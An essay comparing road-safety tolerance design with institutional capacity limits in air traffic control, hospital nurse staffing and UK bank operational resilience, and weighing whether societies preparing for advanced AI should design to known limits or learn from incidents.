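# Do institutions have stable tolerance limits like those of the human body?

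## How road safety designs from the limits of the human body

For most of the history of road safety engineering, engineers used crash records to find the places where people had crashed, then repaired them. Since the 1990s, a growing number of countries have adopted a different method, in which engineers start from the force a human body can survive and work out how fast traffic may travel. This lets them set a safe speed for a junction before anyone has crashed there.

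The same idea might apply to societies preparing for advanced AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Courts, hospitals, banks and power grids can each take only so much strain. If someone could find out how much without waiting for one to fail, governments and AI developers could try to keep the strain below that level. Whether this is realistic depends on how closely these institutions resemble the human body.

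### Treating the places where people have crashed

*Crash-Based Identification (‘Reactive’ Approaches)*, part of the safety manual from PIARC (the World Road Association), describes the older method. Engineers gather police crash reports, typically for three to five years, map the crashes, and count them at every junction and along every stretch of road. If a site's count passes an "investigation threshold", they study it in detail and may change its layout. In one example, a rural stretch with three crashes per kilometre per year might count as hazardous on a network that averages two. The threshold is not based on what a body can bear. PIARC accepts an arbitrary figure but prefers that authorities choose one based on their budget.

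A considerable strength of the method is that it relies on crashes that actually happened. But crashes at any single site are rare and their number varies by chance, which can make an ordinary site look dangerous or hide a dangerous one. A longer record reduces this noise, but the road is more likely to have changed during that time. High-risk sites may also account for only a small share of the roads where people die. In countries with few crash concentrations, the clusters move around the network from year to year (Aarts, 2022, *Road Safety Thematic Report*, a review for the European Commission), so engineers who respond to them will often act too late.

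The general name for this approach is incident learning. It uses the record of past failures and near misses to find out what is dangerous, so somebody has to crash before the danger is identified.

### From force to speed

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed, by a large majority, a road safety bill based on Vision Zero, the government's aim that eventually no one will die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The Netherlands had announced a similar programme, Sustainable Safety, in 1992. Road safety specialists now call both "Safe System" approaches.

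Tingvall and Haworth's *Vision Zero* (1999) sets out the reasoning behind the Swedish policy, starting from the assumption that accidents will go on happening. The International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths* (2016) later supported this assumption with data from some of the pioneering countries. Deliberate violations and risk-taking caused about 30% of serious crashes, and most of the rest came from simple errors by people who were otherwise following the rules. Because better driving cannot bring crashes down to zero, the policy aims to prevent injuries instead. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe intersection might then have more accidents than a less safe one, as long as people walk away from them.

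Next they treat injury as a dose-response function. In the study of poisons, a dose-response curve gives the probability of harm at each level of exposure. Here the dose is mechanical force, and P(x) is the probability of serious injury when a force x acts on the body. P(x) is close to zero for small x and close to one for large x. Serious injury becomes likely above some level T, and the design rule is that x should stay below T in every foreseeable crash. Tingvall and Haworth don't give a curve or say what probability of injury corresponds to T. If the curve is smooth, somebody has to choose that point, so even the road engineer's threshold is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

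There are two ways to obey the rule. Designers can remove the crashes that would exceed T, or they can put something between the force and the body. The physics of the latter is simple enough to write down. A person of mass m who comes to rest from speed v over a distance d feels an average force of

F = mv² / 2d

so the force grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as the stopping distance grows. To keep the average force the same, someone stopping from 70 km/h needs about 5.4 times the distance that someone stopping from 30 km/h needs. A pedestrian has almost none to spare. A belted driver in a head-on collision has the crumpling front of the car, while a driver struck from the side has little more than a door.

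The last step is therefore to sort roads by the kind of collision that can occur on them and give each kind its own maximum speed. Tingvall and Haworth arrive at these:

| Type of road and traffic | Possible travel speed |
|---|---|
| Places where cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
| Intersections where one car can hit another from the side | 50 km/h |
| Roads where cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
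| Roads with no possible side or head-on collision, only impact with the infrastructure | 100+ km/h |

The body is the same in every row. The kind of collision changes, and with it how much of the force reaches the body.

Tingvall and Haworth's table describes long-term possibilities, "given best practice in vehicle design and 100% restraint use". These possibilities also depend on road users being encouraged or forced to use the system as its designers intended. Without seat belts, the 70 km/h row no longer holds. Tingvall and Haworth think it may be unrealistic to build a safe road for unbelted occupants at all, and they want future cars to guarantee belt use and a sober driver. The ITF has since recommended 30, 50 and 70 km/h for much the same situations, although researchers have argued over the exact figures.

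An engineer can use the table, instead of crash history, to grade a road. The paper proposes rating four features: roadsides, lane separation, intersections and unprotected road users. If a road falls short, engineers can lower the speed or improve the road. Sweden's "2+1" roads take the second approach: a barrier down the middle separates oncoming traffic, which prevents head-on collisions and moves the road down a row in the table. Designing a system so that loads stay below a known limit is called tolerance design.

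Sweden's earlier speed limits were based mainly on traffic flow and road width rather than the limits of the human body. According to the Swedish Government's 2007 bill on new speed limits, *Nya hastighetsgränser*, the authorities who introduced the 1971 system used these criteria to assign limits of 90 or 110 km/h, so even narrow roads in the north could have those limits if traffic was light. Other goals still influenced speed limits under Vision Zero. Guidelines from 2005 had the authorities weigh commuting, freight and regional development when choosing between 90 and 110, and the 2007 strategy tested speed limits against all of the government's transport goals. Tingvall and Haworth had written that safety could not be traded for mobility, but Swedish officials continued to make that trade, treating the body's limit as one strong consideration among several.

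The results still look good. Aarts cites an evaluation that estimated Dutch road deaths in 2007 were 30% lower than they would have been without the programme, and an account reporting that Swedish deaths fell by more than half after the Vision Zero measures. But the Dutch programme also stepped up enforcement against speeding and drink-driving, and the Swedish figure is a before-and-after comparison over years when cars were getting safer anyway. The figures are therefore better evidence for the whole package than for the speed table alone.

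The older, reactive method is still in use. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists the method's weaknesses but concludes that no road safety system is complete without a reactive component. The method survives partly because money is limited. *Advantages and disadvantages of reactive black spot and proactive road rating approaches* (2012) says that most countries will not be able to fund a full Safe System for some years, and describes a continuing controversy over whether crash history or road ratings should decide where to spend first.

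### A pedestrian and a hospital

In this report, load means the demand or force on a body or an institution. The tolerance limit is the load above which serious harm or failure becomes likely. The margin is the difference between the current load and that limit, and drift is any rise or fall in the limit over time.

The load on a pedestrian is the force of the impact, and the car's speed is a convenient proxy for it. The limit is roughly 30 km/h if the car has a well-designed front. A car at 20 km/h leaves a margin of 10 km/h, and a car at 50 km/h exceeds the limit by 20 km/h. The limit also drifts because bones weaken with age, so the same person can withstand less force at eighty than at thirty.

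Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive-care beds and enough nurses for all of them. The load is the number of patients who need one of these beds at the same time. On an ordinary day it is 14, which leaves a margin of six. When a twenty-first patient arrives, the hospital keeps running, but a nurse looks after two people instead of one, a surgeon postpones an operation, and the probability that somebody dies who would otherwise have lived starts to rise. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, as it was for T, but a useful number may still exist.

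Then a few nurses resign, and the hospital can staff only 17 beds. Its margin has halved even though patient numbers haven't risen. A new class of nurses would increase the margin. A pedestrian's tolerance takes decades to drift, while a hospital can lose three beds in a month, and a planner who looked only at patient numbers would miss the loss.

### The vocabulary of resilience

People who write about AI and society seldom speak of tolerance limits and usually speak of resilience instead. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the word to mean the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms that general-purpose AI may bring. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, multi-factor authentication helps the hospital resist the attack, splitting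 the network into sealed-off segments helps absorb it, offline backups help the hospital recover, and incident reporting helps it adapt before the next one.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, distinguish two kinds of capacity by timescale. Coping capacity consists of the resources and systems for absorbing, responding to and recovering from a shock in its immediate aftermath. For a biological attack, that includes emergency health services and the depth of medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers the public policies and other measures that reduce risk over the medium and long term, such as preparedness planning or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The framework also includes vulnerability, the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. In the hospital, coping capacity is tonight's spare beds and the staff to run them. Adaptive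 capacity is the ability to raise the limit or reduce the load over time, for example by training more nurses over the next five years.

The meaning of "resilience" varies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines it as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, assessing the possible responses, putting the appropriate ones in place and measuring how well they work. This definition is close to adaptive capacity alone.

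These definitions lack a numerical limit. When Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia, they could collect indicators but found it hard to judge whether the country's capacity was adequate, because they had no defined ideal state of resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. An engineer with the 1999 speed table does not have that difficulty. As Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, the framework also measures a society at only one point in time, so a single assessment would not reveal drift. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts it to measure what companies add to these capacities over time, which helps with this problem but still supplies no limit. UK financial regulation comes closer to setting one with its "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service.

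There is also little evidence that resilience measures work. Bengio and colleagues judge current AI resilience efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as protocols for responding to cyber incidents, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. The report finds little concrete evidence that most of these measures are effective against AI risks, and especially little evidence on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with financial, educational and healthcare systems, where a tolerance limit would be most useful.

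### What tolerance design needs

Four conditions make tolerance design work on the roads.

Doctors can plot injuries against speed in kilometres per hour, and engineers can regulate speed in the same unit, so engineers can enforce a limit that doctors discover. Patients per staffed bed might be a similar measure for hospitals, but a suitable measure for courts is less clear. Cases per judge are easy to count, but the most important harm is a wrong or worthless judgment, which has no obvious place on that scale.

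The limit also stays the same for the life of the design, since a road may last for decades and nobody expects the human skeleton to change much in that time. Tingvall and Haworth recommend their strategy partly because its investment in roads will not be obsolete "over any foreseeable time frame".

It must also be possible to know the limit before a load exceeds it. The 2016 ITF study describes the body's "known, limited" ability to tolerate crash forces, and the National Academies' *Safe System Pillars (Elements/Outcomes)* (2025) ties safe speeds to known human tolerances. People were hurt in the process of gaining that knowledge, but human bodies are numerous and fairly alike, so designers can apply evidence from one crash to a junction where no one has crashed yet. Institutions provide less evidence of this kind, because a country has only one central bank and one supreme court.

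Finally, the body's limit does not depend on who applies the load. A given impact at 30 km/h does the same damage whether the driver was careless, drunk or trying to kill someone. An institution that copes well with a certain volume of accidental demand may cope badly with the same volume from someone who has studied its weaknesses.

The human body comes close enough to meeting all four conditions that we can use its limits to set a speed limit. People disagree about which of the conditions institutions meet. Those who think that a hospital or a payment system meets most of them want to find its limit and design for it now. Others doubt that anyone can know such a limit in advance and would rather learn from incidents. Still others think that the limit can be known but will change, so it has to be measured repeatedly.

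## The case for designing to institutional limits

The argument for finding institutional limits now starts with the people and equipment inside institutions. A nurse can watch only so many patients at once, an air traffic controller can watch only so many aircraft, and buildings and machines have limits too. If part of an institution's tolerance limit is the limit of the people and equipment it depends on, planners can look for that part much as doctors looked for the forces that break bones, and some regulators already do.

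Designing to institutional limits would be especially useful in preparing for AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might strain a hospital. A hospital that knows how many patients its nurses can safely look after can use that number to plan for extra patients, whether they come from a bad flu season or an engineered virus.

### How many aircraft a controller can handle

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides United States airspace into sectors, each with its own controller or team of controllers. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar (2016) explain in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Parameter* that a sector's capacity usually depends on how many aircraft its controllers can safely manage, rather than on the room available to keep aircraft apart. The FAA therefore gives each sector a number, the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP).

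For more than twenty years the FAA worked this number out from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector. It assumed that each aircraft takes up 36 seconds of a controller's time. If an aircraft spends T minutes in the sector on average, then

MAP = T / 0.6

since 36 seconds is 0.6 of a minute. With an average of six minutes the MAP is 10, because ten aircraft at 36 seconds each fill the whole six minutes. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) set a standard ceiling of 18 aircraft, however long the flights lasted. Local staff could move a sector's number up or down by three, or by more if traffic managers and the sector's own specialists agreed.

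Software forecasts the traffic in each sector and marks a period yellow when the count will approach the MAP and red when it will exceed it. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the current rule, recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, which gives staff time to act. They may accept a short overload, split the sector between two teams or bring in another controller. If that isn't enough, they can space the aircraft further apart, reroute some or hold them on the ground. The MAP is an alarm rather than a strict cap. The FAA defines it as the level at which a sector's efficiency may suffer, which is presumably somewhat below the level that endangers aircraft.

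In *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014) describe how a single minute above the MAP set off an alert for a 15-minute period. Traffic managers objected that one busy minute was a poor measure of workload over 15 minutes, and that a change of one or two flights in the forecast could turn alerts on and off repeatedly. Gilbo and his co-authors propose issuing an alert only when several overloaded minutes occur close together. A controller's tolerance apparently depends on the duration of the load as well as its size, which makes it harder to describe than a pedestrian's tolerance for a single impact.

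The 36 seconds were also a simplification. Aircraft merging from two directions need more attention than aircraft flying in line at the same height. Hanson and colleagues compared the formula with the numbers in use at the Miami control centre. In one sector, where flight times varied widely, the MAP was 10 and the formula gave 18. In another, where flight times hardly varied, the MAP was 15 and the formula gave about 11. Hanson and colleagues had no record of why the numbers had been changed, but they believe that local staff had corrected the formula from experience.

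In the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the agency replaced the flight-time formula with a model of workload, because flight time alone ignores how complicated a sector's traffic is. An earlier model from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory shows how such a calculation can work. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, add up the time that a controller spends on background chores, on handovers, on routine checks of each aircraft and on "conflicts", meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For a typical sector containing N aircraft, their figures work out at roughly

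G = 0.10 + 0.019N + 0.0014N(N + 1)

where G is the share of the controller's time that is busy. The 0.10 stands for background work, the middle term for handovers and routine checks, and the last term for conflicts, which grow with the square of the traffic because every new aircraft can conflict with all the others. Eight aircraft keep the controller busy for about 35% of the time and 16 aircraft for about 79%. Twenty would need 107%, which is more time than there is.

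Welch and colleagues set the threshold at 80%, because controllers in earlier simulations reported that a sector was full at about that point. Other researchers put it nearer 70%. In this example, the lower figure would reduce the sector's limit from 16 aircraft to 14, so people can disagree about the threshold and still arrive at similar aircraft limits.

The estimate could be made without waiting for a collision. In *Validation of EnRoute Capacity Model with Peak Counts*, Welch, Andrews and Post (2010) fitted a version of the model to the busiest traffic on record in 790 sectors. This method works best where traffic actually reached the limit of what controllers could handle. In many large sectors, a lack of flights and the FAA's alerts had kept the counts down, so the estimates for those sectors are mostly extrapolated from smaller ones.

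### Patients per nurse

Hospitals offer more direct evidence of harm, because researchers can count deaths. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Aiken and colleagues (2002) linked survey answers from 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals to the records of 232,342 surgical patients. After adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days. The University of Pennsylvania School of Nursing's press release on the study, *More Surgical Patients Die When Nurses' Caseloads Increase*, puts the risk of death 31% higher at eight patients per nurse than at four, which matches four successive 7% increases (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). If 20 of every 1,000 patients died in a hospital with four patients per nurse, about 26 would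 die in a similar hospital with eight.

This looks like a dose-response curve, with a unit that a hospital manager can control. But the study compares different hospitals over the same period, and a hospital that hires few nurses may be worse in other ways that the adjustments miss. Using a single figure of 7% also means treating every extra patient as equally dangerous, which provides no basis for setting the limit at four patients rather than five.

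Later studies deal with part of the first problem. In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (2018), Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues followed 138,133 patients. They compared days with more and fewer nurses within a hospital, so permanent differences between hospitals could not explain the result. The hazard of death rose by 3% for each day a patient spent on a ward with below-average nurse staffing.

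Some governments have set legal limits on caseloads. California passed its law before the Pennsylvania results came out. The Massachusetts Nurses Association (2002) reported that the law was due to require at least one licensed nurse for every six medical and surgical patients, and eventually one for every five. Legislators were responding to a shortage of nurses and a belief that heavy workloads were driving them out of hospitals, so they didn't base the ratio on data relating caseloads to patient deaths.

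A better test comes from Queensland, Australia, which in 2016 began to require certain hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) uses data from before and after the change at 27 of these hospitals and 28 others that did not have to comply, covering more than 400,000 patients. According to India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*, the chance of death and of readmission fell by 7% for each patient removed from a nurse's workload, and hospital stays became 3% shorter. *The Lancet finds Queensland ratios have saved both lives and money*, an article in the union magazine The Lamp, reports that the savings were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

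Finding the same 7% in another country, almost twenty years later and with a comparison group, makes it more likely that staffing itself is the cause. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Aiken worked on both, and the team's slides, *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), list the state's health department among the funders. Even taken at face value, the Queensland result supports having fewer patients per nurse but doesn't show that danger begins at four.

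*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) does use a threshold. It covers 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia and counts a patient as safely covered if nurses can provide more than 90% of the hours of care the patient needs. Safely covered patients had a 59% lower risk of death than the rest. The effect is suspiciously large. Sicker patients need more hours of care, so the same number of nurses gives them lower coverage, and they are more likely to die anyway. The study also compared only patients above 90% with those below, which can't show whether the risk changes sharply at that point.

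The Catalan hospitals kept admitting patients even though their coverage averaged 65.5%, far short of the study's standard for safe care, and hospitals elsewhere stretched their staff even further in the pandemic. A legal minimum doesn't necessarily prevent this. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* reports that only 63% of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013. A hospital has to fill its rota again every day, whereas a barrier down the middle of a road stays in place once an engineer has built it.

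### Limits people discover and limits people decide

Some limits follow from facts about people or equipment, such as how many aircraft someone can keep track of or how long they can concentrate before fatigue causes mistakes. Researchers discover these limits, and training or better tools may move them, but legislation will not. Other limits, such as how long a bank's customers should have to manage without their money, have to be decided by someone because they depend on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

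Most of the numbers in use are partly discovered and partly decided. Queensland's researchers discovered how the risk of death changes with a nurse's caseload, and its government decided on one nurse to four patients. In air traffic control, researchers can estimate how much work each aircraft creates, but the choice between 70% and 80% is partly a decision about how much slack a controller ought to have. Someone who designs to either kind of limit can get the facts wrong, but a decided limit can also be too lenient.

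### Impact tolerances in UK finance

UK financial regulators have built a system of tolerance design around limits that are mostly set by decision. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint policy with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), starts from the assumption that disruptions will occur, much as Vision Zero starts from the assumption that people will crash. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to set their impact tolerances and until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within them.

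A firm begins by choosing its important business services. A service is important if the firm provides it to people outside the firm and its failure could cause customers intolerable harm, endanger the firm or threaten financial stability. Making payments may qualify, but running the firm's own payroll doesn't. The firm still has to protect any internal work that an important service relies on.

For each service, the firm then sets the maximum disruption that it will tolerate. The PRA suggests that the firm imagine the service being down for a certain time, judge the harm, and keep lengthening the outage until the harm becomes unacceptable. If five days without the service would put financial stability at risk, the tolerance must lie within five days. Every tolerance must include a length of time or a deadline, and a firm can add other measures, such as the number or value of delayed transactions.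 The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption at this stage. Like the road engineer's table, the tolerance is based on what the customer or the system can bear.

Next the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind the service, including anything an outside supplier provides. It tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, fixes the weaknesses it finds, and records this work in a self-assessment for its board. The regulators suggest that firms base scenarios on previous incidents and near misses, including those at other companies, so incident learning supplies some of the tests even though it doesn't set the limit.

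Suppose a bank sends 20,000 customer payments an hour on an ordinary day and 60,000 an hour at the end of the month, when wages and rents are due. One payment in a hundred is urgent, such as the money for a house move that afternoon. If the payment system goes down, staff can make 3,000 urgent payments by hand. That many build up in 15 hours on an ordinary day but in only five at the end of the month, after which some customers will go without money they badly need.

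Because a tolerance has to hold at peak times, the bank works from the five hours. It leaves an hour to spare and sets its tolerance at four hours or 240,000 delayed payments, whichever comes first. Its map shows that the service depends on a ledger of customers' accounts, two data centres, an outside company that screens payments for fraud and a dozen operations staff. It then tests three failures at month-end:

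| Failure | Time to restore payments | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut at the main data centre | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Fraud-screening company goes offline | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Attacker corrupts the ledger | 11 hours | None (7 hours over) |

The bank buys a backup that nobody can alter and a clean standby system, then repeats the ledger test and restores payments in three and a half hours, half an hour less than its four-hour tolerance. If month-end traffic later grows to 80,000 payments an hour, 3,000 urgent payments will build up in three and three-quarter hours, and the tolerance will be too long even though nothing at the bank has broken.

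The PRA doesn't want a firm to restart a service just to meet a time limit. If the bank cannot trust its ledger after the attack, sending payments from it might do more harm than waiting.

One bank's tolerance is also a poor guide to the resilience of the whole payment system, because many banks may rely on the same supplier and trouble at one bank can spread to others. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has therefore set a tolerance for the system as a whole, described in the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024). Even in a severe but plausible disruption, the system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. The Bank checks this with cyber stress tests. In the example, a bank that lost its system at four in the afternoon could restore it by half past seven, within its own tolerance, and still miss that day's deadline if the payment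 system had closed.

In the same document, the committee says that no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet materially affected financial stability. This is one of the best arguments for setting limits in advance, because a regulator who relied on past disasters would have had none of this kind to learn from. The lack of such incidents also means that nobody has seen whether the harm would begin where the committee expects.

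### What supervisors found after the deadline

Almost a year after the March 2025 deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress in every part of the regime. Firms had tested their suppliers more rigorously, sometimes jointly with them, and had invested in protected backups and standby data centres. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), lists using scenario tests to inform tolerances among the good practices the FCA saw.

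But the FCA also accepts that many firms would find it hard to stay within tolerance in some scenarios, especially a severe cyberattack or a major outage at an outside supplier. It says firms should include in their tests events such as the 2025 outages at the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and the cyberattacks on Jaguar, M&S and the Co-op. Banks also had failures around the time of the deadline, including one that lasted three days, according to Ashfords' *FCA operational resilience deadline amid high-profile disruptions*.

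So the regime has changed what firms build and buy, but it has not yet brought all of them within their own limits in the scenarios that matter most. The evidence of progress is also fairly weak, because the FCA drew its findings from annual self-assessments, in which firms report how well they performed against tolerances and scenarios they chose themselves.

### Is a decided limit only a target?

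A sceptic could say that an impact tolerance is a policy target with a more scientific name. Changing a speed limit doesn't change the force that breaks a bone, and if the bank in the example had written down eight hours instead of four, its customers would be no better able to wait. The rules make this kind of leniency possible. When firms asked for a definition of "severe but plausible", the regulators left the choice of scenarios to them, arguing that a board which tests against mild scenarios takes inappropriate risks with its own business. That argument is weaker when most of the harm would fall on customers or other banks. Supervisors can challenge a firm's choices, but their challenge also rests on judgement.

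The number is still useful for design, even though the objection is right about where it comes from. The bank chose its four-hour target, but the test then measured how long it needed to rebuild its ledger, which was 11 hours. Because it had a target, the bank could treat that result as a failure, fix the problem and test again. Road engineers also build to a threshold that is partly a decision.

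However, passing the test shows only that the bank can meet its target. To know whether the target protects people, the bank also needs evidence of how harm grows as an outage gets longer. The evidence for nurse staffing is stronger because Aiken, McHugh and their colleagues measured how deaths change with caseload, so a government choosing a ratio has some idea of how it will affect deaths. The bank relies on its estimate of how quickly urgent payments build up, and if that estimate is wrong, it can pass every test and still leave people without money.

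A court could use the same procedure even though nobody knows its true limit. It could set a maximum number of days that anyone may wait in custody for a first hearing, then test whether it could meet that deadline if filings tripled because AI tools made them cheaper. If it failed the test, the court could hire clerks or change how it sorts cases before the filings arrived. The test would not show whether judges working at that pace would still decide cases correctly.

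## The case for learning limits from experience

A court that rehearses for three times as many filings is guessing that the strain will come from more filings. It might instead receive the usual number of cases, but with so much forged evidence that each takes twice as long to decide. Some scholars of risk think such guesses are wrong too often for institutions to rely on them. They would rather institutions let people run into limits in small ways and learn from the experience, while keeping enough staff and money free to deal with surprises.

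### Trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts that his book begins by contrasting "trial and error" with "trial without error". Someone who demands trial without error won't let a new drug or reactor go ahead until its makers have shown that it is safe. Wildavsky calls the broader strategy anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. His alternative is resilience, the capacity to cope with a danger once it has appeared and to come out of it in better shape. An industry that can develop drugs for new diseases provides this kind of resilience.

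Wildavsky thinks resilience is usually better, partly because prediction is hard. If a hospital spends its spare money on equipment for a flu epidemic and then suffers a cyberattack, the equipment will be little help. Nurses who can move between wards would be useful in both. Trial without error also prevents the errors people learn from. A hospital that never lets its wards get busy avoids some harm, but its staff never find out which operations can safely wait. Preventing one risk can also create another, because people who no longer face a danger get out of practice at dealing with it.

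The book accepts, as an exception, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already described one such situation, in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, so people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But Wildavsky did not make such exceptions lightly. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote in a letter titled *Trial Without Error* that the breakdown did not refute his view that taking no risks is the riskiest course of all. He and a road engineer could therefore agree on the principle of learning from small dangers and still disagree about which dangers are small enough.

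### Adjusting during ordinary work

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel looks for lessons in the days when nothing goes wrong. People following what he calls Safety-I try to have as few things as possible go wrong, and they treat variation in how staff work as a source of accidents. He prefers Safety-II, in which people try to make as many things as possible go right. They accept variation as inevitable and often useful, because staff have to adjust to conditions that no rulebook covers.

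Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) give good evidence for this in *Variability*, although they have doubts about Safety-II as a whole. Workers in a dispute with their employer sometimes follow every regulation to the letter, and the work stops. Evidently the organisation had been relying on people to interpret the rules and occasionally bend them.

If Hollnagel is right, a hospital's tolerance limit depends on more than its beds and nurses. When a twenty-first patient arrives at a unit with 20 beds, how well it copes depends largely on whether the staff know who could move to an ordinary ward and which surgeon will agree to wait. A planner couldn't learn this from the staffing rules but might learn it from watching a few busy nights. The staff at the Miami air traffic control centre probably had similar knowledge of their sectors when they changed the official aircraft limits.

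Ordinary work also offers more chances to learn than accidents, which may be years apart. Studying busy nights gives several lessons a month.

### The same argument for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish AI methods, such as a new language model, from the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics.

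Slow adoption gives people time to learn. Developers of self-driving cars tested them in fairly easy conditions, used the data to improve them, and then moved on to harder conditions. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show why AI spreads slowly where errors do serious harm, but it also illustrates safe trial and error. Each trial was small enough that a failure would be bearable, which is fairly close to keeping a load below a limit.

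The essay recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two authors, develops this idea and points out that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm, and AI has been getting better at cyberattacks quickly. For misuse, the paper relies on society's ability to respond.

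Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at sending out fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. When the chokepoint fails, a society that relied on it will have no other defence.

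The example supports them, but it comes from a field with many attacks, nearly all of them survivable. Engineered diseases are a harder case. For these, the two authors recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Wildavsky would have called these measures anticipation, since governments would take them before anyone had released a disease. Unlike tolerance design, they don't require anyone to know how many patients the hospitals can handle.

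Resilience in this sense takes a lot of preparation. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) contrasts it with the "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which has failed to strengthen institutions against pressure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries and firms prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that win the race to develop AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build resilience so far. Many agencies would have to pass rules, find money and share information, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a company.

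### Institutions as fixed points

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation that studies how society can adapt to advanced AI. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat existing organisations, professions and forms of government as "fixed points" that technology must fit around. In drug development, their example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds promising drugs much faster. Many people end the discussion there, but STABL's founders want to ask next whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient.

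This criticism applies to a careless kind of tolerance design. Suppose a court can handle only 1,000 filings a month because clerks type each one's details into a computer by hand. If the government caps filings at 1,000, it prevents overload but also keeps a bad procedure in place, which harms people who need a hearing. Replacing the procedure would be better. A government can often raise an institution's limit, whereas road engineers can only work around the strength of a bone.

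A tolerance designer can accept all this, since designing for a limit doesn't rule out changing it. Sweden's road barriers and the bank's standby system were improvements of this kind. The disagreement is about the years before the reform is ready. STABL's founders grant that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to making preservation of the status quo a goal in itself.

### Designing the hazard out

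In *Safety-III* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, opposes Hollnagel's approach. She thinks almost nobody works the way Safety-I describes, because people in nearly every industry try to prevent accidents before they happen. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments to prevent infections. Engineers look for hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to a loss, and try to design the system so that it can't enter them.

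One of Leveson's examples is the tubing that carries medicine, oxygen and liquid food to patients. A nurse who connects the wrong tubes can kill someone. A hospital can train its nurses to be careful, which reduces the number of mistakes, or it can buy tubes with connectors that don't fit together, which prevents this mistake altogether. The connectors work however busy the nurse is, so nobody has to measure how many patients she can look after before she mixes up tubes, or wait for a death to find out. Leveson would use methods that limit the damage after a mistake only as a last resort or as an extra layer of protection.

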